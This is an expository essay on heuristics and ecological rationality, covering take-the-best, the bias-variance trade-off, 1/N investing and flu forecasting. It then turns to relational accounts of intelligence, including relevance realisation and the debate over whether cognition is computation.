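A baker who forecasts tomorrow's sales from only the last ten days ignores most of her records, and after a lasting rise in demand this makes her forecasts more accurate. Psychologists use the word heuristic for a rule that leaves out available information on purpose. Some of them argue that heuristics are often the rational choice in a large world, an idea that goes back to Herbert Simon.

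### Good enough offers

In the 1950s Simon proposed that people satisfice instead of maximising. Someone who satisfices sets an aspiration level (the least she would consider good enough), looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches it.

Suppose a woman is selling her house. One offer arrives each week, equally likely to be anywhere between £200,000 and £300,000, and each week of waiting costs her £2,000. The table shows what she would earn on average with each of three aspiration levels.

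| Aspiration level | Weeks until an offer reaches it | Price | Price minus cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| £250,000 | 2 | £275,000 | £271,000 |
| £280,000 | 5 | £290,000 | £280,000 |
| £295,000 | 20 | £297,500 | £257,500 |

With an aspiration level of £280,000, the seller does as well as any method could. Yet Simon at first thought of satisficing as a poor substitute for maximising, and remarked that people satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The seller can calculate the £280,000 figure only if she knows how offers vary and what waiting costs. If she doesn't, she can start high and lower her level when no offer reaches it. Any level between £270,000 and £290,000 will earn her within £5,000 of the best result.

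Whether a level of £280,000 is sensible depends on the market as well as on the seller. Simon later compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, since nobody can see how scissors cut by looking at one blade. Another example is a fielder running to catch a high ball. Experiments suggest that players watch the ball and adjust their running speed so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, which brings them to where it lands. They could in principle calculate that place from the ball's speed, angle and spin and from the wind, but they don't seem to do so. The gaze rule works only once the ball is high in the air. Earlier, the player needs to run so that the ball appears to rise at a constant rate.

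Gigerenzer developed Simon's idea into ecological rationality, the view that a strategy is rational to the extent that it succeeds in its environment. Calling a rule ecologically rational therefore makes a claim about its performance, which anyone can test once the rule's supporters specify the environment, the measure of success and the rival methods.

A quick rule may be worth using despite its mistakes because it saves effort. Resource rationality already allows for this, as with the courier who accepted a longer drive to avoid hours of planning. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) make the stronger claim that a rule which ignores information can be more accurate than one which uses it, even if gathering information and calculating take no effort.

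### Bias and variance

This sounds paradoxical, but it follows from a standard result in statistics. Suppose a forecaster learns from a sample of data and then predicts a number. With a different sample, she would have made a different prediction. Let g be her prediction, and let ḡ be the average of the predictions she would make from all possible samples of the same size. The outcome is f + e, where f is the true average and e is random noise. Her error is then

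f + e − g = (f − ḡ) + (ḡ − g) + e

To find the expected squared error, we square this and average it over all samples and outcomes. The products of different terms disappear, because ḡ − g and e both average zero and have nothing to do with each other. This leaves

expected squared error = (f − ḡ)² + average of (g − ḡ)² + average of e²

or bias² + variance + noise. Bias is how far her method is from the truth on average, and variance is how much her predictions change with the sample she happens to get. Nobody can reduce the noise by choosing a better method. A flexible method can match many patterns and so usually has low bias, but it also picks up accidents in the data, which increases its variance.

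Suppose a bakery has two branches, which sell an average of 100 and 110 loaves a day. Daily sales at each have a standard deviation of 20. The owner does not know these figures. She can forecast each branch's sales from its own records, or pool the records and use one average for both. The table gives the expected squared error of each method as bias² + variance + noise.

| Days of records from each branch | Separate averages | One shared average |
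|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 + 100 + 400 = 500 | 25 + 50 + 400 = 475 |
| 8 | 0 + 50 + 400 = 450 | 25 + 25 + 400 = 450 |
| 16 | 0 + 25 + 400 = 425 | 25 + 12.5 + 400 = 437.5 |

The shared average is off by five loaves on average however much data she has, but it uses twice as many days, which halves its variance. It is more accurate than separate averages with fewer than eight days of records and less accurate with more. If the branches sold 100 and 140 loaves, it would be less accurate however few records she had. So the best method depends on the amount of data and on how much the branches' sales differ, which she does not know.

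In a similar example, Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves of different complexity to random samples of 30 days from London's daily temperatures in 2000. More complex curves fitted the samples better, but a fairly simple curve best predicted temperatures on the other days. In an artificial version where they knew the true pattern, a curve too simple to match it predicted better than a much more complex curve that could match it.

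The bias-variance formula applies to squared errors, but many tests of heuristics count only right and wrong answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that bias and variance do not simply add up in that case. Bias does no harm by itself if a method's average prediction falls on the correct side of the line between answers. If the average falls on the wrong side, some variance helps, because the method will occasionally be right by luck. The general trade-off between bias and variance remains, but we cannot use their sum to predict which method will get more answers right.

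### Two cities and three cues

In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) proposed take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things has more of something, such as which of two cities has more people. The rule uses cues, which here are yes-or-no facts about each city. A cue gives an answer only when it is true of one city but not the other, and its validity is the proportion of those answers that are correct. Suppose someone has learned the following from cities she knows and now has to compare two invented cities, Arden and Belford.

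| Cue | Correct answers | Validity | Arden | Belford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-division football team | 45 of 50 | 0.9 | no | no |
| Regional capital | 32 of 40 | 0.8 | yes | no |
| University | 36 of 60 | 0.6 | no | yes |

She starts with the cue that has the highest validity, which is whether a city has a top-division team. Neither city does, so she moves on to the next cue. Arden is a regional capital and Belford is not, so she concludes that Arden is larger and stops without considering Belford's university. Someone who used tallying, which counts the cues in each city's favour, would find one for each and have to guess.

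The two rules can also give different answers. Suppose Arden had only a football team, while Belford was a regional capital with a university. Take-the-best would choose Arden, but tallying would choose Belford by two cues to one. If the cues provide independent evidence, we can check the answer by multiplying their odds. The team gives odds of 9 to 1 in Arden's favour. Being a capital gives 4 to 1 in Belford's favour and the university 1.5 to 1, or 6 to 1 together. The overall odds are therefore 9 to 6 that Arden is larger, so stopping at the first cue gives the more likely answer.

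In general, take-the-best gives the same answers as a method that weighs every cue when the cues are independent and the odds for each one are higher than the product of the odds for all the cues below it. If the university cue had a validity of 0.7, the evidence for Belford would be 9.3 to 1, and stopping at the football team would be a slight mistake.

### Twenty contests with regression

In the 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes and others found that giving every cue the same weight predicted almost as well as regression, and sometimes better. Regression is the standard statistical method for finding the weights that best fit the data. When Dawes presented the results at conferences, distinguished audience members told him they were impossible. The comparison was a little unfair to regression, because researchers had tested regression, but not equal weights, on data they had not used for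 fitting.

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein removed this imbalance in 1999. They used 20 datasets, ten of them from a textbook on regression. The subjects included school dropout rates and the fertility of fish, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart*. Each method was used to predict which of two schools, fish or other items scored higher. The table gives averages over the 20 datasets.

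| Method | Cues used | Correct on data used for fitting | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression made the worst predictions, even though it fitted the data best. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, experienced decision theorists had guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression, and none had guessed that it would do better.

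Its lead is only three correct answers in a hundred, and the 20 datasets are not a random sample of the problems people face. Earlier work had suggested that equal weights do well when the cues predict the outcome only moderately, when there are ten or fewer items per cue, and when the cues overlap. Regression should do better when there are thousands of items and the outcome is predictable.

Take-the-best has also been tested against methods that can be stronger than regression. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues compared it with a neural network and other machine-learning methods on city populations. It matched or beat them with up to 40 per cent of the cities as training data, but did worse with more. Brighton later pointed out that the test had included the training cities, which favours methods that fit past data closely. When he tested only on new cities, take-the-best did best at every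 sample size.

Most of these rival methods estimate how the cues depend on one another, and so does a variant of take-the-best. After choosing its first cue, the variant recalculates the validity of the others using only the pairs that the first cue left undecided. For example, being a regional capital might be a poorer guide to size among cities without a football team. The variant fits known data better than the original, but on new cities it does no better than the machine-learning methods. A likely reason is that each recalculation uses fewer pairs.

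Gigerenzer and Brighton compared the two versions in two artificial environments. The original predicted better in one and worse in the other, where the cues were unrelated. It had no bias in either, so almost all of the difference came from variance. Ignoring how cues are related can therefore increase variance as well as reduce it, so requiring less calculation does not by itself make a rule safer.

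### Using some of the information

Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love offered a different explanation of these results in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018). Bayesian regression starts with a prior, which is an expectation about the weights before seeing the data. If the prior is very weak, the result is ordinary regression. Parpart and colleagues proved that if a suitable prior is made infinitely strong, the model gives the same answers as tallying or take-the-best. Models between these extremes use all the data but give some of it less influence, and they predicted best in all their simulations.

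Ignoring information can be as good as using it with the right prior, but never better. With four days of records, the bakery's owner could forecast each branch by starting from the shared average and moving a third of the way towards that branch's own average. Her squared bias would be about 11 and her variance about 56, so her error would be 467 including noise, compared with 475 for the shared average and 500 for separate ones. Moving any distance less than two thirds of the way would beat using the shared average alone. If the branches were identical, the shared average would be best, but a Bayesian who was certain they were identical would use it too.

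A statistician's blog post, Minimally Sufficient's *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"* (2018), similarly calls equal-weight models "extreme regularizers". Regularising means restricting a model so that it does not fit accidents in the data too closely. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite ridge regression, a common form of regularisation, as another case where adding bias improves predictions. So both sides agree that unrestricted regression is a poor choice when data are few.

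Parpart and colleagues are right that the benefit in these contests comes from restricting what a method can learn, and that ignoring information is only one way to do this. But the owner who moves a third of the way needs some idea of how different the branches are. If she is badly wrong, she may do worse than with the shared average, and if she estimates the difference from four days of sales, she introduces a new source of error. Parpart and colleagues also set aside the effort of calculation. A person comparing cities in her head might reasonably use take-the-best even if she knew of a slightly better method.

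The result also explains why heuristics do not refute the principle, accepted by many Bayesians, that free information cannot be expected to make a person's decision worse. The principle assumes that the person uses the information correctly, whereas regression on a small sample treats accidental patterns as real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes exceptions to the principle, for instance in games, where other people may respond to what a player knows, and when a person has no single set of probabilities.

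More recent machine-learning research supports the emphasis on priors. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), Noah Hollmann and colleagues trained a neural network on millions of artificial datasets, which gave it something like a prior about the patterns that data usually contain. It then predicted better than established methods on datasets with up to 10,000 rows. The team did not test it against take-the-best, but their result weakens the argument that a general-purpose method must do badly when data are scarce, since a very flexible method can still start with useful expectations.

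### Dividing money equally

Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for showing how to divide money among investments to get the best balance of return and risk. He reportedly divided his own retirement savings equally among his investments. This is the 1/N rule, where N is the number of investments.

To use Markowitz's method, an investor must know each investment's average return, how much that return varies, and how each pair of investments moves together. That means 350 numbers for 25 investments and 1,325 for 50. The average returns are especially hard to estimate. If a share's yearly return has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average over ten years will typically miss the true figure by about 6 points, which is more than the difference between many good and mediocre investments.

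In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared the 1/N rule with 14 models, including Markowitz's and several designed to reduce such errors, on seven sets of investment data. They typically fitted each model to ten years of returns, used it to choose a portfolio for the next month, then moved forward a month and repeated the process. No model consistently beat 1/N on the Sharpe ratio (extra return divided by risk), the certain return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio, or the amount of trading required. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that 1/N came first out of 15 on the certain return, second on trading and fifth on the Sharpe ratio.

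DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated that Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data for 25 investments, and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50, before it could be expected to beat an equal split. In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins quotes a popular version of the claim that gives the 500-year figure and adds that the same shares would still have to exist. He warns that the story "gets messier" in the research behind it.

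These figures come from a model of a stable market, based on American share prices. Nothing unforeseen happens in the model, and the optimiser loses because it has too little data. The calculation is therefore strong evidence about the effect of small samples, but little evidence that 1/N is suited to a large world, where unforeseeable events can happen.

Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) that the fault lay in estimating returns from short, recent samples, not in the optimisation itself. When they used longer samples, or simple but plausible assumptions about returns, the optimised portfolios usually did better than equally weighted ones. This is a fair objection, since no sensible adviser would assume that a share's recent returns will simply continue.

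Investors can also use only a small part of the information. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* argues for rules based only on how much each investment's returns vary. Under one such rule, a fund whose returns vary half as much as another's gets twice as much money. For 25 funds, this rule requires 25 estimates instead of 350 and does not require estimating average returns.

Later tests have had mixed results. Economists who repeated the original comparison in 2024 found that changing the length of the data or the time between trades still did not make optimised portfolios beat 1/N systematically. But researchers studying Chinese shares found that optimised portfolios kept their advantage after trading costs, provided they could not sell short (sell borrowed shares in the hope that the price will fall). A ban on short selling also limits how far an optimiser can act on mistaken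 estimates.

The 1/N rule also leaves an important choice to whoever writes the list of investments. An employee who divides her money equally puts 80 per cent in shares if her pension plan offers four share funds and one bond fund, but only 20 per cent if it offers one share fund and four bond funds. Dawes made a similar point about his equal weights, which work only if someone with good judgement has chosen the cues.

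### Last week's flu

Google Flu Trends used internet searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu. Its engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries, and at first the estimates followed the official figures closely. In 2009 the system missed the outbreak of swine flu, which did not follow the usual winter pattern. Google then increased the number of variables to about 160, and the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. Google closed the service in 2015.

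In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) compared Google's estimates with a rule they call the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's share will be the same as last week's. Between March 2007 and August 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, and Google's was 0.38. The rule could miss the start of an outbreak by a week, but would then catch up.

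A regression on the same single number did as well as the rule. The official figures change as late reports come in, so a forecaster working at the time would have had only the first version. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues used these early figures, regression had an average error of 0.24, the rule 0.27 and Google 0.42. The rule was still closer than regression in more than half the weeks, but its larger misses gave it a higher average error. Google's system therefore forecast poorly on either test, but the early figures give little reason to prefer the rule to a very simple regression.

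Being simple was not enough either. Another rule also used only one number, the figure from a year earlier, but that figure was out of date. The rule had an average error of 0.73 and missed swine flu.

To plan its staffing, a hospital needs forecasts for several weeks ahead, and repeating the latest figure should be less useful over that span. Sarabeth Mathis and colleagues (2024) evaluated forecasts of American hospital admissions for flu up to four weeks ahead, made by teams in a competition run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Their baseline repeated the latest figure. Only 6 of 23 models beat it in the 2021–22 season, but 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. A forecast that combined the teams' models beat it in both seasons. The baseline was therefore hard to beat, and combining many models was a more reliable way to do so than trusting a single one.

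### Choosing from the toolbox

No single rule works best in every environment, so Gigerenzer and Brighton describe the mind as having an "adaptive toolbox" of rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2016 comparison by Jan Malte Lichtenberg and Özgür Şimşek, which found that no simple linear rule predicted well on all of the benchmark datasets, but that almost every dataset had some simple rule that did. To benefit from this, a person has to be able to tell in advance which rule will predict well.

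What a person remembers sometimes determines which rule she can use. Before a match at Wimbledon in 2003, a visitor who had heard of Andy Roddick but not of Tommy Robredo could use the recognition heuristic, which predicts that the familiar player will win. She could not use take-the-best, because she knew nothing about Robredo. A tennis expert who knows every player cannot use the recognition heuristic. At the 2003 and 2005 tournaments, it predicted the winners at least as well as the official rankings did.

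In other cases, the surroundings determine the order of the cues. A red deer stag challenging a rival first hears him roar, then walks alongside him, and fights only if neither has given way. Take-the-best would start with the fight because it is the best test of strength, but it is also the most dangerous, so the stag's order is safer.

People can also draw a simple rule from experience. Managers at an airline and a clothing company treated customers as lost if they had bought nothing for nine months. In a 2008 study that Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite, this rule misclassified 23 per cent of the airline's customers, compared with 27 per cent for a complex statistical model. For the clothing company, the rule misclassified 17 per cent and the model 25 per cent. At an online CD shop, the rule and the model did equally well.

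These examples explain some choices, but Gigerenzer and Brighton accept that researchers are far from fully understanding how people choose. The conditions under which a rule works are also hard to check. A person can know that take-the-best will lose nothing by stopping early only if she knows the validities of the cues she will ignore. Fifty cities make 1,225 pairs, and someone has to learn from enough of them to order the cues. Critics therefore argue that take-the-best seems to take little effort only because its supporters do not count this preparation. Its supporters reply that people can get a good enough order from a few examples or from other people.

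In *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, Patricia Rich, Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2021) challenge the idea that evolution or learning has already fitted people's toolbox of simple rules to their surroundings. They show that fitting a toolbox to an environment is computationally intractable, meaning that adaptation would need an astronomical amount of computation to guarantee even modest success. The problem remained intractable under several plausible assumptions that might have made it easier.

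Rich and colleagues' result covers every possible method of searching, given a standard assumption in computer science about which problems are hard. This makes it stronger than a count of possible toolboxes, which would not prove the point by itself. Ten cues, for example, can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, but anyone who knows their validities can sort them in moments.

Defenders of heuristics can answer that evolution guarantees nothing and only has to produce rules better than those of competitors. They can also answer that real environments might be much easier than the worst cases that determine whether a problem counts as intractable. Both replies are reasonable, but defenders who rely on them must give up the general assurance that people's rules suit their surroundings and show instead that a particular rule works in a particular place. Gigerenzer objects to expected utility partly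 because people often cannot compute the best choice. If nobody can feasibly compute a good toolbox, the same objection applies to his own theory, unless people get their rules in some other way.

### From old datasets to a large world

In *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) apply the distinction between small and large worlds to learning from observations. A manufacturer can use geometry to find the tin can that holds 12 ounces of soup with the least metal, and be sure that no better design exists. The designer of an aircraft's flight controls cannot be sure that a design is the best possible, because nobody can list all the conditions the aircraft will meet. They argue that calling a method optimal is misleading in cases like the aircraft's, since its optimality depends on assumptions that may be false.

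The 20 datasets are closer to the tin can than this argument suggests. Researchers had already chosen the schools or fish, the cues and the outcome to predict. They divided the items at random, so the test data came from the same source as the data used to fit the methods. A cue that predicted school dropout in one half was likely to predict it in the other. The contests therefore test how well each method copes with small samples, but not how well it copes with other difficulties of a large world, such as a new kind of school or a cue that stops working.

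The portfolio and flu studies are better evidence because they test predictions of later data from earlier data. Swine flu surprised Google's engineers, and the recency heuristic adjusted to it quickly. Katsikopoulos and colleagues propose as a general principle that complex methods do well in stable conditions and simple rules do well when conditions change unpredictably. They cite a review of economic forecasts from 1998, in which economists predicted government spending better than simple rules did, interest rates worse, and economic growth about equally well.

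However, researchers who collect past successes may overlook the failures. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also cite a rule for American presidential elections that the historian Allan Lichtman helped develop from the elections of 1860 to 1980. It counts how many of 13 statements about the country and the candidates are true, and they say it had correctly predicted every election since 1984. That is true only if Al Gore counts as the winner in 2000 because he won the popular vote, and Donald Trump counts as the winner in 2016 although he lost it. In 2024 Lichtman predicted that Kamala Harris would win, and she lost both the popular vote and the presidency. Whether the winner is consistently defined by the popular vote or by the presidency, the rule has been right in 9 of 11 elections. That is still a good record, but several of those elections were easy to predict.

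Although a simple rule is unaffected by information it leaves out, it can still fail when the information it uses changes. An airline that kept its nine-month rule during the pandemic of 2020 would have written off many loyal passengers who could not fly. The statistical model would probably have made the same mistake, since it also relied on past purchases. A manager could easily have avoided it because she knew why people had stopped buying tickets, which neither method could take into account.

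## Relational accounts of intelligence

Relational accounts of intelligence hold that what matters in a situation depends on an agent's body and aims, its surroundings and the other agents around it. They therefore place intelligence in how all of these fit together, and not just in a procedure inside the head. On these accounts, thinking is mainly a matter of recognising what a situation means, and calculation may come afterwards. For example, the airline manager who kept her customers in 2020 needed to realise that the pandemic had changed what nine months without a ticket meant, rather than to find a better formula.

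### Stairs, a photocopier and a drinks can

The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordance" for what surroundings offer an animal, whether good or bad. An affordance depends on the organism as well as on its surroundings. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, compare a paramecium and a porpoise in water. The paramecium is so small that water is like syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through. The porpoise hardly notices the thickness and needs a streamlined body.

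Researchers can measure affordances. In 1984 William Warren showed short and tall men images of stairs and asked which ones they could climb without using their hands. Both groups judged that they could climb steps up to about 0.88 times their leg length, which was close to their physical limit. By that ratio, a 75-centimetre step is too high for a man with 80-centimetre legs but not for one with 90-centimetre legs. This is good evidence that people see stairs in relation to their own bodies, but they could still be doing so by calculation, with the brain estimating both lengths and comparing them.

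While working at Xerox, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied how people use plans by filming pairs of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system was designed to identify what users were doing by matching their actions to a plan for the job. It could detect a raised cover or a pressed button, but not the users' discussion of what had gone wrong. If they made a mistake that happened to match a step in the plan, it displayed the next instruction, and they assumed that nothing was wrong. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman concluded that plans are a resource for action but do not control it. For example, a canoeist may plan her route down rapids, but she relies on her skills once she is in them.

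Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied in 1993 that a program built on symbols can also act this way if its plans are broad strategies that it revises as information arrives. They had a point, because the copier Suchman studied could barely detect its users, which made it a poor test of what programs can do. Her evidence about how people use instructions is stronger.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks tried to do without plans. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarises his view as the claim that the world is its own best model. In the late 1980s Jonathan Connell, working in Brooks's laboratory at MIT, built Herbert, a robot that collected empty drinks cans from offices. One part of its control system drove it towards anything shaped like a table, and another turned it to face anything shaped like a can. The arm reached out when the wheels stopped, and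 the hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers. If a person put a can in the hand, Herbert carried it off as if it had found the can itself. Interruptions did little harm because the robot had no plan to revise. But it had only one job, and its builders had already decided that cans mattered and how to detect them.

### An ant on stilts

A desert ant looking for food keeps track of how far it has walked and in which direction. If it goes 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, it can return to its nest in a straight line of 50 metres. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) uses this ant to illustrate pluralism, the view that intelligence consists of many capacities, each tied to an environment. The ant's method suits bare ground but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks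 are a better guide. Realists, who think intelligence is a single capacity, reply that an ant and a hiker solve the same problem by different means, but pluralists answer that it is the same problem only to an observer.

Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has a drawback. If every strategy that keeps a species alive counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything.

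In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf glued stilts to the legs of ants that had just walked 10 metres to some food. On the way back, the ants went about 15 metres before they began to search for the nest. They seem to measure distance in steps, and the stilts had made their steps longer. This supports the idea that an animal measures the world by its own body. But the ants also relied on an internal record, which they followed even when it led them past the nest, so a relational account of their navigation still has to include that record.

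### A problem that nobody has set

Jaeger and colleagues go much further and argue that cognition is not computation at all. They start from the premise that inference needs a well-defined problem. An organism in a large world must first define one by picking out what is relevant. What is relevant depends on the organism's own goals, which come from having to keep itself alive. They call this process relevance realisation and argue that nobody can fully formalise it, so no algorithm can fully capture it.

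They base the premise about inference on Simon and Allen Newell's definition of a problem as a starting state, a goal, a set of permitted actions and some constraints. They say that heuristics need these things too, and therefore belong to small worlds. That is fair for take-the-best, which compares two cities using cues that someone has already chosen. But a method can have well-defined inputs without a list of everything that might happen. The rule that forecast this week's flu from last week's used no list of possible epidemics, and its forecasts still adjusted when swine flu arrived.

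The next premise Jaeger and colleagues defend is that organisms must frame their own problems. They support it with a regress much like the one Dreyfus described for robots, in which every calculation of what is relevant depends on an earlier one. This is a strong objection to any theory that explains all framing as deliberate calculation, but the regress stops as soon as the organism relies on a habit it did not choose.

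Their simplest example, a bacterium swimming towards sugar, works this way. The bacterium changes direction less often when the concentration is rising. Jaeger and colleagues call this an evolved habit with very little flexibility, produced by trial and error over many generations, and they count it as basic relevance realisation. An engineer could write the same rule in a few lines of code, and programs can also improve by trial and error. So if a program cannot realise relevance, it must be for some other reason. Jaeger and colleagues think the reason is where the goals come from.

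### Goals of one's own

A living cell makes enzymes, which speed up the reactions that build the cell, including those that make more enzymes. It also has to maintain its membrane and the conditions inside it, and each of these processes depends on the others. If the cell stops repairing itself, it dies. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that every organism has at least one goal that nobody gave it, which is to keep itself going. Sugar is good for a bacterium because it serves that goal. A program's target, by contrast, comes from a programmer. Jaeger and colleagues regard the "rewards" used in reinforcement learning as a metaphor.

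Relevance almost certainly depends on some goal, but it is much less clear that the goal must be one's own. An accountant looking for fraud can tell which invoices are suspicious even if she does not care about the company. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that she cares about her salary, and ultimately about staying alive. That may explain why she does the work, but not how she picks out the suspicious invoices.

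The need to survive also explains rather little of what people want. A hunger striker risks death for a political cause, and the cause determines what is relevant to him. Jaeger and colleagues say in a footnote that nobody yet fully understands how the need to stay alive relates to other norms.

*Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) turns relevance realisation into a software design, although Jaeger and colleagues had argued that software can only mimic it. The program, R3Con, answers questions about large collections of documents. A language model summarises what each document contributes to the question, then rereads each document alongside the summaries of all the others. Finally, it organises the information into a suitable structure, such as a table, and works out the answer.

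In one test, R3Con had to use the letters, diaries and newspaper reports that make up the novel Dracula to find everyone whom Dracula kills, directly or indirectly, on his way to England and during his stay there. One newspaper reports that an unknown man's body was found tied to a ship's wheel, and the captain writes in the ship's log that he will tie his hands to the wheel. R3Con's summary of the newspaper report identified the body as the captain's only after a second reading. R3Con found all 13 victims, while nine other methods missed the deaths of the ship's crew. The novel was probably in the models' training data, but most of the other methods used the same model as R3Con.

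R3Con scored about 20 and 8 percentage points higher than the next-best method on two sets of questions about real documents. Theologitis and colleagues were testing their own system, and another language model marked the answers, but the result is still evidence that a program with no goals of its own can revise what it treats as relevant as it gets more information. It doesn't show that a program can find its own questions, because people supplied both the questions and the documents.

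### Uses for a screwdriver

Jaeger and colleagues think nobody can fully formalise relevance, partly because the features that might matter in a large world have no property in common and nobody can list them in advance. The biologist Stuart Kauffman, whose work they draw on, likes to ask for all the uses of a screwdriver. It can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and somebody will always think of another use.

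Kauffman is probably right that no complete list exists, but a fixed procedure can produce things that nobody has listed. In 2006 NASA launched satellites with an antenna that a program had designed by altering shapes at random and keeping the ones that worked best. The antenna looked like a bent paper clip, a shape its engineers had not thought of, though they had chosen how to measure success and how the program could bend the wire. A program that learns may therefore still be able to do a task that cannot be formalised in advance, at least when someone has specified what counts as doing well.

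Jaeger and colleagues anticipate this kind of reply, arguing that a program which chooses between several frames still works within a larger frame defined by a programmer. In one sense this is true of every program, but it is a very weak limit. A memory of only 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a number with 302 digits. The designer has fixed all of these states in advance but has foreseen at most a tiny fraction of them.

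A more serious limit on what a program can learn is that it cannot respond to anything that leaves no trace in its inputs. The airline's model could not have learned about a virus from ticket sales alone. People have fixed senses too, but they build instruments and ask each other questions. Experiments can determine whether a program with cameras, internet access and money to spend could do the same.

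The comparison with Gödel's incompleteness theorem helps their case less. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, leaves some true statements unproved. Jaeger and colleagues argue that formal methods likewise always miss something in a large world. But organisms miss things too, as McDermott said of people and spoons, so a program would not need a complete theory of relevance to match them.

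Relational accounts get their most mathematical support from the biologist Robert Rosen, who argued in 1991 that no algorithm can completely capture a system in which every component that makes something is itself made by another component. Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho concluded in 2006 that Rosen's central proof is wrong, and A. H. Louie defended the proof the next year. In 2009 Matteo Mossio and colleagues expressed Rosen's system in the lambda calculus, a formal language that can express any computer program.

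In a footnote, Jaeger and colleagues respond to Mossio's work by saying that the program only repeats operations on symbols, while a cell physically builds its parts, none of which can start working without the others. They also agree with Mossio that Rosen's claim about computability misses the point, and say that the real issue is whether life can be formalised. They are right that a simulated cell makes no enzymes. But by replying this way they give up Rosen's promised mathematical proof, and the case then rests on the arguments about lists and regresses.

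### Mimicry and milder views

Even if organisms do something that no formal model fully captures, a program may still perform some of the same tasks. A good simulation of a brain would not prove that the brain is a computer, just as a simulated storm does not make anyone wet. But a program that adds two numbers has really added them. Picking out a suspicious invoice seems more like adding than like simulating a storm, since anyone who receives the right invoice can use it, however the program found it.

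Jaeger had made the bolder claim in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) that artificial general intelligence is impossible within the current algorithmic approach, however large the models become. He argued that their architecture is too "flat" for the circular organisation that natural agency requires. This claim is hard to test because a critic can call any success "mimicry". Language models have now mastered games without instructions, but Jaeger could reasonably call those games small worlds. To make the claim testable, he would have to name in advance a task that mimicry could not accomplish. Open-ended research, at which two agents recently failed, would be a good candidate.

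Riedl and Vervaeke, two of Jaeger's co-authors, defend a milder view in *Rationality and relevance realization*. They argue that an organism faces trade-offs, such as between efficiency and robustness, that it cannot settle in advance and must keep rebalancing as its circumstances change. They therefore ask how well organism and environment continue to fit each other, rather than which strategy is optimal. Riedl had also tried to reconcile the axioms with simple rules, each of which is useful once the problem has been framed.

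This view doesn't require cognition to be more than computation, and it fits the earlier examples well. For example, the omelette calculation was sound once the cook had a table. The view is harder to test, because someone has to choose a measure of "fit", such as food gathered or money earned, before anyone can check whether constant renegotiation does better than a fixed rule.

### Acting on a story

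People seldom frame a problem alone. In *Narratives, Probabilities, and the Currency of Thought* (2023), Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett defend Conviction Narrative Theory in reply to 27 sets of commentators. According to the theory, people facing radical uncertainty, where they cannot calculate meaningful probabilities, act on narratives that they partly pick up from others. Suppose a woman is thinking of opening a café. She has heard that young families are moving into the area, which explains the new playground and rising rents. She uses this story to imagine the café in two years, and goes ahead if that future attracts her but not if it frightens her. The story helps her keep going through a bad winter, though it may also lead her to ignore signs that the café is failing.

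The theory's best experimental support is belief digitisation, people's tendency to make predictions as if the likelier explanation were certain. Suppose a shop's sales have fallen, and its owner thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that roadworks are to blame and a 30 per cent chance that a new rival is. If the cause is the roadworks, sales will return to 100 a day. If it is the rival, they will stay at 60. The probability-weighted forecast is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88, but an owner who followed this tendency would predict 100. People in the experiments did feel less sure of their prediction when the other explanation pointed to a different result. The exceptions to the tendency are mostly cases where the less likely possibility is dangerous.

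Some commentators would reduce the theory to probability. The neuroscientist Karl Friston wants to express narratives in probabilistic terms. Jinich-Diamant and Christov-Moore suggest that uncertain situations are simply those in which people rely more on their prior probabilities and less on new evidence. Johnson and colleagues doubt that people have such probabilities for things like the price of copper in twenty years, and think that anyone who gave a number would be making it up. They add that a person can judge one event more likely than another without using probabilities, just as she can see that one bag holds more black marbles than another without counting them.

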